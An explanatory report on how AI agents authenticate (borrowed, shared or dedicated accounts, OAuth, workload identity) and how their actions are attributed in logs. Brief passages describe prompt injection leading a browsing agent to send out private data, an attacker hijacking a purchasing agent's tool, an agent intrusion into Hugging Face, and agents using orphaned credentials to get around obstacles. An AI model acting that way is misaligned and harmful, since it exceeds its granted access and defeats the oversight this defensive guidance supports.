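# Separate credentials for AI agents and the attribution of their actions

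## What an AI agent logs in with

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on other computer systems, such as querying a database, changing code or sending an email. Most of those systems require a login. Some organisations let the agent use an employee's account, some give it an account that several programs share, and some create an account for that agent alone. The choice affects what the agent can access. It also affects attribution, which means establishing from records which agent acted, in which session, and on whose authority.

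Companies have run unattended software for decades, and that software needed accounts too. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe agents' login problems as mostly familiar ones, such as people sharing credentials and programs having more access than they need. The newer element is that agents act on decisions they make while running, whereas traditional software follows rules that someone wrote beforehand. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) treats this difference as the defining feature of an agent.

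### One request, from the model to the log

Suppose an engineer, Alice, asks an agent why last night's backup failed, and the answer is in a file on her company's cloud storage. The language model cannot open that file itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a Claude model outputs a structured request containing the name of a tool and some arguments, in this case perhaps "read file" and the file's location. An ordinary program around the model performs the operation and sends back the result, and the model then outputs either another request or an answer for Alice. One question can take many such rounds. Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search, but in the most common case the developer's code runs the tool.

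The program surrounding the model logs in. It holds a credential, which is whatever a user presents to prove who they are or what they may do, and attaches it to the request it sends to the storage service. The model doesn't need to see the credential. It may come across one anyway, because agents routinely read configuration files and logs, where NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected.

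When the request arrives, the storage service first checks the credential and works out which account it belongs to, a step called authentication. It then checks whether the account, or the particular token, has permission for this operation, which is called authorization. The two checks can fail separately, and web services have a different error code for each. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), which sets rules for one common type of credential, assigns error 401 to an expired or cancelled token and error 403 to a valid token with too little permission.

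The service also writes a log entry, and if the credential identifies only Alice, the service has only her name to record. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the documentation for part of the audit log in Amazon's cloud service, has a sample entry for a user also named Alice. It contains the type of identity (an ordinary user), some account identifiers, a field for the key that signed the request, and the user name "Alice". No field in that part of the entry identifies the person or program using the key. Elsewhere, the full record can include a network address and a short description that the calling software gives of itself, such as the name and version of a command-line tool. These are useful clues, but software can send any description.

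### Passwords, keys, tokens and accounts

A principal is any person or program that a system recognises as able to log in and act. Alice is a principal, and so is the program that makes the nightly backups if it has its own account.

A password is a secret that a person types to log in. An API key does a similar job for software. It is a long string that a service issues to a developer, whose program sends it with every request. A travel website, for example, might send one to a weather service each time it fetches a forecast. NIST points out that a fixed API key does not prove identity, since anyone with a copy can make the same calls, and that such keys tend to give access to a whole service rather than part of it.

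A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who holds it, without further proof of identity, like a cinema ticket. It usually has a time limit. The sample token in Jones and Hardt lasts for 3,600 seconds, so a mail program with a token like that could fetch Alice's messages for an hour. During that hour, a stranger with a copy of the token could fetch them too.

An agent can also use a service account, which Google Cloud defines as an account typically used by an application rather than a person. It has no password, and nobody can sign in to it through a browser. Google Cloud gives the example of an account with "travelexpenses" in its name, for a machine that runs a travel expenses application. A service account may belong to one program or serve several.

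OAuth is a standard way to give a program limited access to someone's account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords instead. The program has to store the password, and it gains far more access than it needs. The owner can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too, and a break-in at any of them exposes everything the password protects. In the paper's example of OAuth, a printing service needs access to someone's photos on a photo-sharing site. The owner signs in to a server trusted by the site and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service a token that allows a specific kind of access for a limited time, so the service never handles the password. OAuth also covers a program that acts on its own behalf, which presents its own credentials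 to receive a token.

Agents now use the same machinery. The Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to tools and data, had no authentication in its first design, according to South. It now uses OAuth as its main method of authorizing agents, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

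### Four arrangements

Whatever the technology, the credential that an agent presents falls under one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the agent presents | What the receiving system sees |
|---|---|---|
| A person's account | Alice's own password, key or token (a borrowed credential) | It sees Alice. |
| A shared account | A credential for an account that other agents, programs or people also use | It sees the account, with no sign of which user of the account is acting. |
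| The agent's own account | A credential that belongs to this agent and to no person or other program (an agent identity) | It sees the agent, with no sign of the person who gave it the task. |
| A credential that names both | A token for this agent's work on Alice's behalf | It sees that this agent is acting for Alice. |

Letting an agent use a person's credential takes the least setup. NIST describes this as a common pattern, and it includes the many agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's local account, with whatever access that account has. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents while they run, states that the agent's action then looks the same as the person's own in every later log. Identity specialists call it impersonation when the receiving system receives only the user's identity and not the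 agent's. The term does not imply bad intent, since the user may have set up the agent.

Google Cloud tells its customers that its audit logs record the service account that made a change but not the application that used the account. If several applications share the account, the customer may be unable to trace an action to the right one. Sharing credentials is still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, cites figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right.

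Microsoft sells accounts for AI agents through its Entra identity system. Each account, called an agent identity, has its own identifiers and is the primary account the agent uses to log in. Some older systems accept only user accounts, so an administrator can pair the agent identity with a second account that those systems treat as a user's. Microsoft says that the activity logs for Graph, its main programming interface, record agent identities as applications and their paired accounts as users, so administrators have to combine these logs with the sign-in logs to tell which entries came from agents. An agent can log in to its account with a stored key or with a workload identity, which a system issues to a running program after checking where and how it runs.

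A credential that names both the agent and the user lets the agent act as the user's delegate instead of impersonating the user. Under the IETF's 2020 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a delegate keeps an identity separate from that of the user it represents, and the token can name both.

One agent can move between these arrangements. South describes hybrid agents that work independently part of the time and on a user's behalf the rest. The same software might therefore use its own account for a nightly check and a token with Alice's name in it when she asks a question.

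### Four questions about who acted

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states the aim of traceable identity as being able to establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". For someone reading a log, it helps to break this into four questions:

1. Which account made the request?
2. Which agent was using the account?
3. Which agent instance was it, meaning which running copy or session?
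4. Whose instruction was it carrying out?

Answering one of these questions often leaves the next unanswered. Suppose the log entry for the deleted backup file in the earlier example names a service account, "backup-tools". If three agents share the account, the entry doesn't show which of them deleted the file. If only one agent uses it but forty copies of that agent were running at the time, the investigator knows which agent acted but still has forty sessions to look through. Even after finding the right copy, the investigator may not know whether it was working for Alice, for one of her colleagues or on a timer.

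A single agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at once, as Otsuka and colleagues note. This is easy to overlook because people talk about "the agent" as if there were only one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work together, therefore calls for identifiers that let investigators tell individual instances apart, even when they are otherwise identical. Some existing logs can already record this information. When a program in Amazon's cloud, AWS, takes on a role, which is a set of permissions that it holds temporarily, the log entry includes a session name as well as the role, and an organisation could use a different session name for each run. AWS also lets administrators require a "source identity" that records the original user behind the role.

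For groups of agents, *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agent systems, separates the questions of who requested an action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, which tool they used, under whose authority they acted and within which limits. The planner and the executor can be different agents with different accounts, and the receiving system's log will normally contain only the account that made the call.

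All of this assumes that an investigator can see the relevant records, which is hard when an agent acts on another organisation's systems. The affected service has records of the network traffic and the names of the accounts used on its systems. The company that hosts the language model has logs of each session and of the customer account behind it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) shows that neither set of records alone connects the action to the customer. Its example is the 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in one of its evaluations, but nobody knew whose agents they were until the two investigations were connected.

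### Why a script is easier to trace

A conventional backup script runs at two every morning and does the same thing each time. If it has its own service account, an investigator can come close to answering all four questions from a log entry under that account. The account identifies the script, the time identifies the run, and the instruction came from whoever wrote or scheduled the script. An investigator who doubts that the script deleted a file can check its code for a delete command.

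An agent has no such code to read. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can apply least privilege, the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs, when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The same unpredictability hinders an investigator working backwards from a log. Rerunning the request may not help, because the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs, as Otsuka and colleagues point out.

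Instructions to an agent are also looser than a click on a "delete" button, which is a clear and recordable command. South contrasts the click with a user who forwards a long email thread along with a request, or uploads a scanned invoice and adds a voice command, and leaves the agent to work out what they have authorised. The instructions may also come from someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or document, and the model treats it as a command. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that reads such text and starts sending out private data. Even if the log recorded the correct account, agent and instance, an investigator would be wrong to assume that the instruction came from the agent's user. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with wide permissions that someone without those permissions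 has led it to misuse.

Long tasks and chains of agents make it even harder to find the person behind an action. An agent may keep working after the session in which its user authorised it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises organisations to decide in advance whether its credentials then expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval. *SARC* warns that when one agent hands work to others, the log should not reduce the result to "the agent decided X", because a reader then cannot tell whether the agent was following a delegated decision or made its own.

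Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that agents use the same networks and many of the same accounts as people, leave many of the same traces, and are hard to identify for the same reasons as human attackers. Agents differ in that they act faster, operate across many outside systems, and can cause harm that no operator intended.

The link between an account and its usual user is weaker for an agent than for a script. A script uses the credential its author gave it, but an agent that meets an obstacle may try several ways to reach its goal, and NIST warns that it may find and use an orphaned credential, one that was left behind and still works. The log would then show the name of a real account whose owner had nothing to do with the request.

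## The case for using a person's account or a shared one

Alice already has an account, so it is often simplest to let her agent use it. Nobody has to request a new account or decide what it should have access to. Her company has already given her access to the backup logs but not the payroll records, and the same limits apply to an agent that logs in as her. Those limits may still give the agent much more access than its task needs.

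The company also has routines for managing employees' accounts. If Alice moves to another team, the IT department changes her access, and the agent's access changes with it. If she leaves, IT closes her account and the agent can no longer log in with it, even if everyone has forgotten that the agent exists.

Using an employee's account also gives the company someone to ask when things go wrong. Alice started the agent, chose its task and let it use her access, and she can explain those decisions to her manager. The log may not show whether she or the agent deleted a file, but it identifies her in either case, whereas a service account may be traceable only to whoever set it up two years ago.

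### The "agents are just apps" argument

Johnson (2025) argues in *Agents are Just Apps* that the industry is overcomplicating the problem. Jerod Johnson writes for CData, which sells software that connects agents to business data. He limits his argument to agents that act on behalf of a person or have a person in the loop, and thinks these are much like the apps that companies have deployed for decades. They take input, make decisions and request actions, but he writes that they "don't own data" and "don't authenticate directly." He accepts that agents are less predictable than ordinary apps, but sees this as a reason to restrict their permissions rather than give them identities.

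Companies already have ways to let apps act for users, such as OAuth. A Slack bot, for example, can hold a token that covers only certain channels or types of message. Johnson thinks the important question is "Can this app, acting for this user, perform this action on this resource?" rather than "Who is this agent?" He wants the software that carries out the agent's requests to check each one for this permission.

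With CData's Connect AI, the user connects an account at a service such as Salesforce, which stores customer records, or Jira, which tracks tasks and support tickets. The model then calls a general tool for querying data or running a procedure, and Connect AI performs the operation with credentials linked to the user. If the user can only read Salesforce records, the agent can only read them too. A company can also restrict the agent further, for example by letting it only view Jira tickets that the user can delete. An agent can therefore use a person's account without getting all of that person's permissions, provided it has no other way to reach the service.

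Johnson predicts two problems if companies give agents their own identities. He calls the first "privilege bloat". The company gives an agent broad access so that it can do its job, and the agent can then read or change data that its users shouldn't see. The second is "IAM (identity and access management) sprawl". A company that creates an identity for every agent, or every running copy, ends up with dozens or hundreds of accounts that are hard to manage, audit and remove.

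He illustrates the excess access with an internal support agent that has a service account for Jira. Someone tells it to find and close all open tickets, and it closes hundreds within seconds, with no approval step and no record of which user asked. The example is a good argument against giving an agent wide permissions and letting anyone instruct it, but a weaker one against separate identities in general. The company could have let the same account create tickets but not close them, and an agent using the account of a manager who can close every ticket would have obeyed the same instruction.

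Another difficulty with the comparison to apps is that apps usually do have identities. *A team lead's guide to AI agent credentials* (Dodds, 2026) describes the normal OAuth procedure for a team: an administrator registers the app once, the app gets its own client ID and secret, and each member then connects a personal account to it. The service can identify both the app making a call and the user it is calling for. If agents are just apps, the same procedure would give each agent its own registration. Johnson's argument is strongest against treating agents as extra employees with standing permissions, but much weaker against identifying them at all.

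### Coding agents on engineers' laptops

Many coding agents use a person's account even though nobody decided that they should. An engineer installs the agent on her laptop so that it can read her project, edit the code and run the tests. Programs on a laptop normally run under the account of the person who starts them, so the agent runs under hers.

When Alice starts the agent from a terminal window, the operating system runs it as one of her programs, like her text editor. The system checks which user a program runs under before letting it open a file, so the agent can open any file Alice can unless someone has confined it. It also receives a copy of the settings in her terminal session, where developers often keep keys. If Alice has logged in to the company's cloud storage with a command-line tool that saved a token in her home folder, the agent can run the same tool. The tool attaches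 the saved token, so the storage service treats the request as Alice's, even though she never gave the agent a credential.

An agent that runs under a person's account is useful largely because it can work with that person's setup and access. If a test fails only on Alice's machine, with her settings and her connection to the test database, an agent working there can reproduce the failure. If the agent had a separate account, someone would first have to set up its own copy of all that.

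The drawback is that a laptop usually holds more secrets than its owner remembers. Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, describes how Postman, which makes tools for working with APIs, scanned its engineers' machines for stored secrets, including in command histories and the ".env" files where developers keep a project's settings. A few people accounted for most of the risk, and one laptop held 14% of it. Chehab also cites the security company GitGuardian's finding that a working secret ends up in an average of eight places on the same machine. He is promoting Postman's product for keeping keys off laptops, but his account fits NIST's warning about unprotected keys.

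An agent on that laptop would have had no more access than the engineer, which is the advantage claimed for borrowed accounts. But the engineer's access included every key she had saved and forgotten, and some of those keys may have belonged to other accounts. Chehab adds that most users don't know which APIs they use, and can name perhaps half of them when asked. It's hard for Alice to take responsibility for lending her access if she doesn't know what it includes.

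### The separate case for a shared service account

A person's account suits work that the person is there to start, but is a poor fit for a job that runs every night. The person might be on holiday, or the login might need confirmation from their phone at two in the morning, and the job stops if they leave the company.

Dodds, whose company Kody sells a system for managing agents' credentials, recommends that a credential belong to the team if the team will still need it after the person who set it up leaves. One of his examples is the account of a bot that deploys code. Such a service account can run unattended for years while the team's members change.

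Using an existing account is also quick. If the security team has already approved a "backup-tools" account that can reach the right storage, adding an agent means copying one key into one configuration file. NIST accepts that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a first version working. Afterwards there is only one credential to store and renew. If three agents check the same backups and need identical permissions, giving them separate accounts would not reduce what any of them can reach. It would, however, help someone who later wants to know which agent did something or to cut off only one.

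Sharing can also start more casually. In an example from Dodds, an engineer builds an agent workflow that turns customer emails into tasks in Linear, a program for tracking work. Three colleagues want to use it, but each needs a Linear key, and one asks, "can I just use yours?" Dodds says no, because each person should file tasks under their own name. He reserves team credentials for the team's work and warns that using them for individual work makes every action look like the bot's.

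The arguments for one practice don't apply well to the other. An agent that uses Alice's account is limited to her permissions, and she can be held responsible for what it does. A shared service account doesn't automatically provide either of these, but it can keep working after an employee leaves, which hers can't. A company that copies Alice's personal key into a nightly job used by six people gets the weaknesses of both practices, since the log records work she didn't start under her name and the job fails when she leaves.

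### How common the practices are

Three surveys give figures, and companies that sell products in this area paid for or ran all of them. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results of Postman's survey in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*. The other two come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that promotes good security practice. The identity company Aembit commissioned *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), and Strata, another identity company, commissioned *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

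| Survey | Who answered | How agents log in |
|---|---|---|
| Postman, reported by Pogorelec in November 2026 | Nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives | About three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other API client. About a third give every agent its own identity. About four in ten have not worked it out. |
| Cloud Security Alliance with Aembit, January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | 52% use workload identities, 43% use shared service accounts and 31% let agents work under human users' identities. |
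| Cloud Security Alliance with Strata, September and October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals | 44% use or plan to use static API keys, and 43% usernames and passwords. Strata also gives 35% for shared service accounts. |

The Aembit survey has the most direct figures for both practices. Its percentages are shares of organisations, not agents, and they add up to 126% because one organisation can use several methods. A company with 500 agents on their own identities and one on an engineer's account would count towards the 31%. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), puts these numbers under the claim that "Most AI agents borrow identities". The survey can't support that claim because it didn't count agents, and the most common answer was workload identities.

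Postman's "same credentials as any other API client" is a looser category that includes agents sharing a key with other software, but doesn't separate people's keys from service accounts. A quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production, fewer than the third that reported giving every agent an identity. If both figures are shares of the same group, some organisations must have been describing pilots or policies.

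Postman also compared companies by whether they are "API-first", meaning that they design an API before the software around it. Among API-first companies, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of those that aren't API-first at all. The API-first companies were also more likely to give every agent its own identity. Both results can hold if fewer API-first companies are still undecided, and Pogorelec points out that these companies run many more agents. The researchers warn that the survey shows correlation, not causation. They add that the API-first group contains more executives and directors, who may not know their teams' daily work.

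In the Strata survey, 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions in all environments. Strata describes this as tracing actions "back to a human sponsor", but the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the wording "to a human or system". Under the second wording, a company that can trace a deletion only as far as "backup-tools" could count itself in the 28%, so the share that can trace actions to a person may be lower. Another 46% of respondents could trace actions in some environments, 9% could not trace them at all and 16% were unsure. These are shares of all respondents, but only 40% of organisations had agents in production and another 31% were running pilots or tests, so some of those who couldn't trace their agents may not have had any.

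Strata's summary also states that 44% of organisations "use" static API keys, but the press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) gives 44% as the share that "use or plan to use" them.

Aembit and Strata each paid for their survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts handled the data. Postman mainly recommends giving every agent its own identity, and it sells a product for controlling agents' access. These commercial interests don't make the answers false, but the answers are self-reported, and the published results don't include a check against login records. Employees who let an agent use their account may never have told the security team. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of enterprises had AI agents they didn't know about, and a respondent can't report how an unknown agent logs in.

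The two smaller surveys are also imprecise. Even a random sample of 228 would give a result of 43% a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and people who choose to answer an online survey about agent security are not a random sample. Still, the surveys roughly agree that sharing or borrowing credentials is common. Their figures, including the 45.6% for shared API keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite, all fall between three and five in ten organisations. It isn't clear from these figures whether organisations that share credentials have more incidents than those that don't, which is what someone choosing between the arrangements would most like to know.

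### What separate identities cost

Giving each agent its own credentials takes work, so carelessness may not be the only reason companies share them. Someone has to create each identity, decide what it can access, and take responsibility for it. Someone also has to check every few months that the agent still needs its access, and close the identity when the agent is no longer in use. For employees, hiring and leaving prompt much of this work, but an agent has no end date unless somebody sets one.

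Chehab says that before Postman first ran Yoda, an agent for its sales and marketing work, staff read through its code and found that it needed 16 credentials for 12 providers and 42 endpoints (the addresses at which an API accepts requests). A company with 100 agents like Yoda would have to keep 1,600 credentials and 4,200 endpoint permissions up to date, though many would overlap. Chehab says such a list is fairly easy to derive because a developer has typed the calls into the code. This method doesn't work for a coding agent, which writes its own commands as it goes.

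The number of agents is growing. In the Strata survey, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, and 31% expected to have between 101 and 500 a year later. If every running copy of an agent also had its own identity, an agent that ran a thousand sessions a day would need a thousand new identities a day. No administrator could create these by hand, so a company would need a system that issued them automatically and let them expire, and a team to run it.

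It is often unclear which team that would be. In the Aembit survey, 28% of respondents said that the security team leads on agents' identity and access, 21% said development or engineering, and 19% said IT. Only 9% named the identity and access team as the main owner. A third didn't know how often their organisation replaced agents' credentials, and 32% weren't certain how much time it took to set up and maintain a typical agent's login. Johnson may be right that separate identities aren't worth the cost for some companies, but many companies don't know what that cost is.

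Retiring old identities looks like the weakest point of giving agents separate credentials. According to Pogorelec, only 9% of organisations in Postman's survey have a process for retiring an agent, and fewer than a quarter keep a list of the agents they run. An identity that nobody closes becomes one of the orphaned credentials that NIST warns about. A company that creates 300 agent identities and never removes any could end up less secure than before.

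Sharing an account avoids only part of this work. Someone still has to switch off an unwanted agent on a shared account, and the agent is harder to notice because it has no separate entry in any list of accounts. Sharing avoids the most work when an agent runs on Alice's laptop while she watches it and stops when she closes the window, and much less when an agent runs for months on a server.

### NIST's reply on local accounts and long-lived keys

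In an August 2026 post, NIST rejects both practices and calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". But it acknowledges that running an agent under a local user account is convenient and that many developers prefer to work on their own machines.

NIST's main objection concerns the claim that a borrowed account leaves someone responsible. It argues that agents running commands as the user undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove that a person took an action so that they can't credibly deny it. If the log shows that Alice approved a payment, she can say that the agent did it, and her employer can't use the log to prove her wrong. She might be right, because an agent can act without its user's full understanding or consent. Her employer can still make a rule that she answers for everything done under her account. That may be enough for a broken test server, but it is less satisfactory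 for financial transactions and health records, which NIST singles out as areas that depend on this kind of proof.

NIST also objects that agents scattered across laptops are hard to keep in a central register and encourage people to store fixed keys in local files. It considers those keys a problem in themselves, because agents carry them across many networks and tools where they could leak. Many agents run only briefly, but their credentials last much longer. NIST recommends credentials that expire soon, cover only what the task needs and work only at the intended service. It also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the program holds a private key and uses it to sign a small proof for each request, so a thief can't use a stolen token without that key.

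A company could adopt these measures without giving its agents separate identities, because a short-lived token can also be issued in Alice's name. NIST's objections to fixed keys are therefore easier to address than its objection to impersonation. A team that wants to keep the convenience of using Alice's account can at least stop leaving permanent keys where the agent can find them.

NIST expects local agents to persist, even though many people believe that cloud systems will be more secure. It recommends using a hardened harness, which is a program around the model that restricts what the model can do, or a sandbox, such as a container where the agent can run code but access only a few resources. For example, Alice could put her coding agent in a container with the project folder and one temporary token. The storage service would still identify the agent as Alice, but the agent could no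 longer read the rest of her home folder.

People may not take the trouble to set up separate credentials for agents. Strata says that teams share human credentials with agents because they have no alternative, whereas NIST says that the essential standards already exist. Both could be right if the standards are available but take longer to set up than pasting in a key. A commenter on NIST's post, writing for the identity project Atsign, says people share credentials because they want to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon, and doubts that guidance will change this. NIST comes close to agreeing about consumers, whose agents a bank or shop can do little to control. It expects those customers to keep handing over their passwords unless the secure way to connect an agent is also the easy way.

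## The case for giving each agent its own account

Letting an agent use Alice's account is easy, but it makes it harder for her company to tell what the agent did or to stop it. If the company instead creates an account called "backup-checker" that only the backup agent uses, an action logged under that name isn't Alice's unless she has used the agent's credential. The company can also limit the account to reading the backup logs, and can close it without locking Alice out of her own.

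The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls distinct identities for agents its most important recommendation. The foundation maintains login standards, and a group of its members who work on identity systems wrote the response. They also argue that separate identities make stolen accounts easier to detect. Security teams look for stolen accounts by watching for behaviour unusual for the owner. If Alice normally opens thirty files a day, an alarm can go off when her account opens four thousand at night. Once her agent works nights under her account, the company must accept false alarms or make the alarm less sensitive, and a thief with her password becomes harder to notice.

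Members of the group report seeing private equity firms let AI assistants log in as partners to read email and documents about mergers, and insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The group gives no names or numbers, so it's hard to tell how common this is.

A separate account doesn't make the agent itself safer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies in May 2026, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to be doing its job.

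### Where the official recommendations differ

NIST, the OpenID group, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) all recommend giving agents their own identities. These recommendations are expert advice rather than trial results, and they differ on several practical points.

Proposals differ on what to tie an agent's identity to. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. The OpenID group wants the credential linked to both the agent's software and the person or organisation it works for, with that link recorded in every log entry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tie agents to approved roles in a trusted register. They want organisations to compare the register regularly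 with the agents that are running, and to refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. That would help with forgotten agents, provided somebody removes old entries. According to Bengio and colleagues, China's internet regulator has proposed a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

They also differ on how long a credential should last. The OpenID Foundation group is the most definite, saying that most agents' tokens should expire within minutes. Its members had found working systems that stored tokens with four-month lifetimes. The six agencies want credentials to expire when the job is complete and agents to supply a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged request.

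An agent can have its own identity without having permanent permissions. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to set permissions for the current task rather than attach them to a lasting agent identity, and the OpenID group wants agents to hold no standing privileges by default. Both support separate identities but don't want agents to have permanent access, which answers part of Johnson's objection about "privilege bloat".

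The Singapore Consensus divides the work in more detail. The company that trains the model should announce important changes to it, such as further training. The agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials, the organisation using the agent manages them, and the cloud provider supplies a trusted environment in which they work. If any of these parties neglects its share, the others may not notice. For example, an organisation won't know to recheck an agent if nobody tells it that the model has changed.

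The widest disagreement is about what agents should be used for once they have identities. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. The OpenID group considers the lack of verifiable identity one barrier to using agents in regulated industries, and expects adoption to be easier once that barrier is removed. A bank could follow all of the OpenID group's advice and still go against the agencies' advice by letting an agent handle loan applications.

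One part of the group's response is already out of date. In March 2026 the group complained that OpenAI and Anthropic still required API keys for direct access to their models, which forced companies to keep the kind of fixed secret they were trying to eliminate. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* now describes how a program running on Google's cloud can instead exchange a Google identity token, which lasts about an hour, for temporary access to Claude.

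### How a program proves what it is

If an agent logs in to its own account with a key from a configuration file, any program that can read the file can log in as the agent. Workload identity avoids this by checking the program itself. NIST and the OpenID group both point to SPIFFE, a standard for naming programs and proving their identity, which the SPIRE software implements. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) traces the design to earlier systems at Google, Facebook and Netflix, so the approach is much older than current AI agents.

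SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process, which works roughly like this:

1. An administrator registers the program. The entry pairs a name with the conditions that a program must meet to receive it. In Vega's example, a payments service must run on an Amazon server in a certain security group, in a certain part of the company's container system, under a certain service account and from a certain container image, which is a packaged copy of its code.
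2. The machine proves its own identity. Each machine runs a helper program, which SPIRE calls an "agent" although it has nothing to do with AI. On an Amazon server, the helper sends SPIRE's central server an identity document from Amazon, and the central server asks Amazon to confirm it. The helper then receives the entries for programs that may run on that machine.
3. The program starts and asks the helper for an identity. It doesn't need a password to do this, or even need to know its own name. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up details such as its user account, file location and container.
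4. The helper compares those details with the registered conditions. If they match, it gives the program a private key and a short-lived identity document, usually a certificate with the central server's signature.
5. The program presents the certificate to another service, such as the company's file storage. The service checks the signature, and the program uses its private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it. The storage service can prove its own identity in the same way.
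6. The helper supplies a new key and certificate before the old ones expire, and the cycle continues for as long as the program runs.

Nobody has to paste a permanent key into a file, and a thief who copies the program's key and certificate can use them only until they expire. The default lifetime is one hour, which is longer than the OpenID group wants for most agents, but an administrator can shorten it for each identity. SPIFFE can issue a token instead of a certificate, though Vega recommends certificates where possible because anyone who intercepts a token can reuse it.

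SPIFFE deals only with authentication, so an administrator still has to decide which files "backup-checker" may read.

### What the checks leave unproved

These checks give the storage service good reason to believe that the caller met the registered conditions. How much this reveals about an AI agent depends on what the conditions cover. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identities of the model (its trained weights), the agent (its instructions and tools) and the workload (the running program). They say that SPIRE, which checks the workload, authenticates the container and not its content.

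If the conditions include the container image, changing the agent's packaged code produces a different image, which fails the check. This comes close to the six agencies' recommendation that agents prove they are running expected, unmodified code. But the model often runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic. If that company replaced the model, the image on the customer's machine would stay the same and the agent would still receive its certificate.

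An agent can also receive instructions after the check. Suppose a company starts two agents from the same image, then tells one to report failed backups and the other to delete old backups. Both can receive the same identity. The OpenID group thinks an agent's identity should include the configuration that shapes its behaviour, but acknowledges that existing frameworks cannot represent this. A company could record a fingerprint of the agent's fixed instructions, which Otsuka and colleagues list as an identifier. The fingerprint would not cover the emails and web pages that the agent reads later, and an agent that follows a prompt injection in one of them still has a valid certificate.

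Loose conditions weaken the check further. If the only condition on Alice's laptop is that the program runs under her user account, her text editor also qualifies. If the conditions describe only a container, every process inside it qualifies, including a command the agent has just written.

Otsuka and colleagues say that workload identity distinguishes copies of the same agent. But under SPIFFE, copies that meet the same conditions receive the same name, so an investigator also needs separate entries for each copy or a record of which session ran on which machine.

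### Agent identities at AI companies

Several companies besides Microsoft now include agent identities in their products. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud's Agent Engine gives each agent its own principal and ties its credentials to a trusted environment, so stolen credentials won't work elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud has a similar service. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, which lets a website check that they came from the agent. That is useful to an online shop, but it solves a different problem from Google's system, which helps a company tell its own agents apart.

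These are products for customers, so they are weak evidence of how the companies identify the agents they use internally to write code or run experiments. A company can sell separate identities for agents and still let its engineers' coding agents use the engineers' accounts.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes the company's own use of Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in the workplace chat program Slack and is in public beta. Anthropic found that Claude became more useful as staff connected it to more systems, because it could combine a chat, a document, a support ticket and a database query in one answer. The post gives no figures for this and doesn't compare security incidents with those under borrowed accounts. It also reports that the teams who benefit most give Claude generous access from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the six agencies' advice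 never to give agents broad access.

### Claude Tag in a shared channel

An example in Anthropic's documentation shows why it is awkward for an agent to use a person's account in a group chat. Jordan asks Claude what is left to do before a launch. Sam then replies in the same thread and asks Claude to include some vendor quotes, and Claude adds them to its answer. If Claude had been logged in as Jordan, Sam would have been directing a program with Jordan's access.

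Anthropic's second reason is that agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. The OpenID group had also asked whose permissions should apply when an agent serves a shared channel of twelve people with different levels of access, and found no existing framework that could represent the answer. Anthropic gives the permissions to the channel, so Claude has the same access whoever asks. Some members can therefore use Claude to reach things they can't reach themselves.

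Anthropic's post describes a separate identity for each private channel and a shared one for all the public channels in a workspace. For example, Claude in the legal team's private channel can't read code unless an administrator has granted access there. Anthropic's newer documentation for one type of connection specifies that each agent belongs to one channel, and that if someone deletes and recreates the channel, the new agent gets a new identifier.

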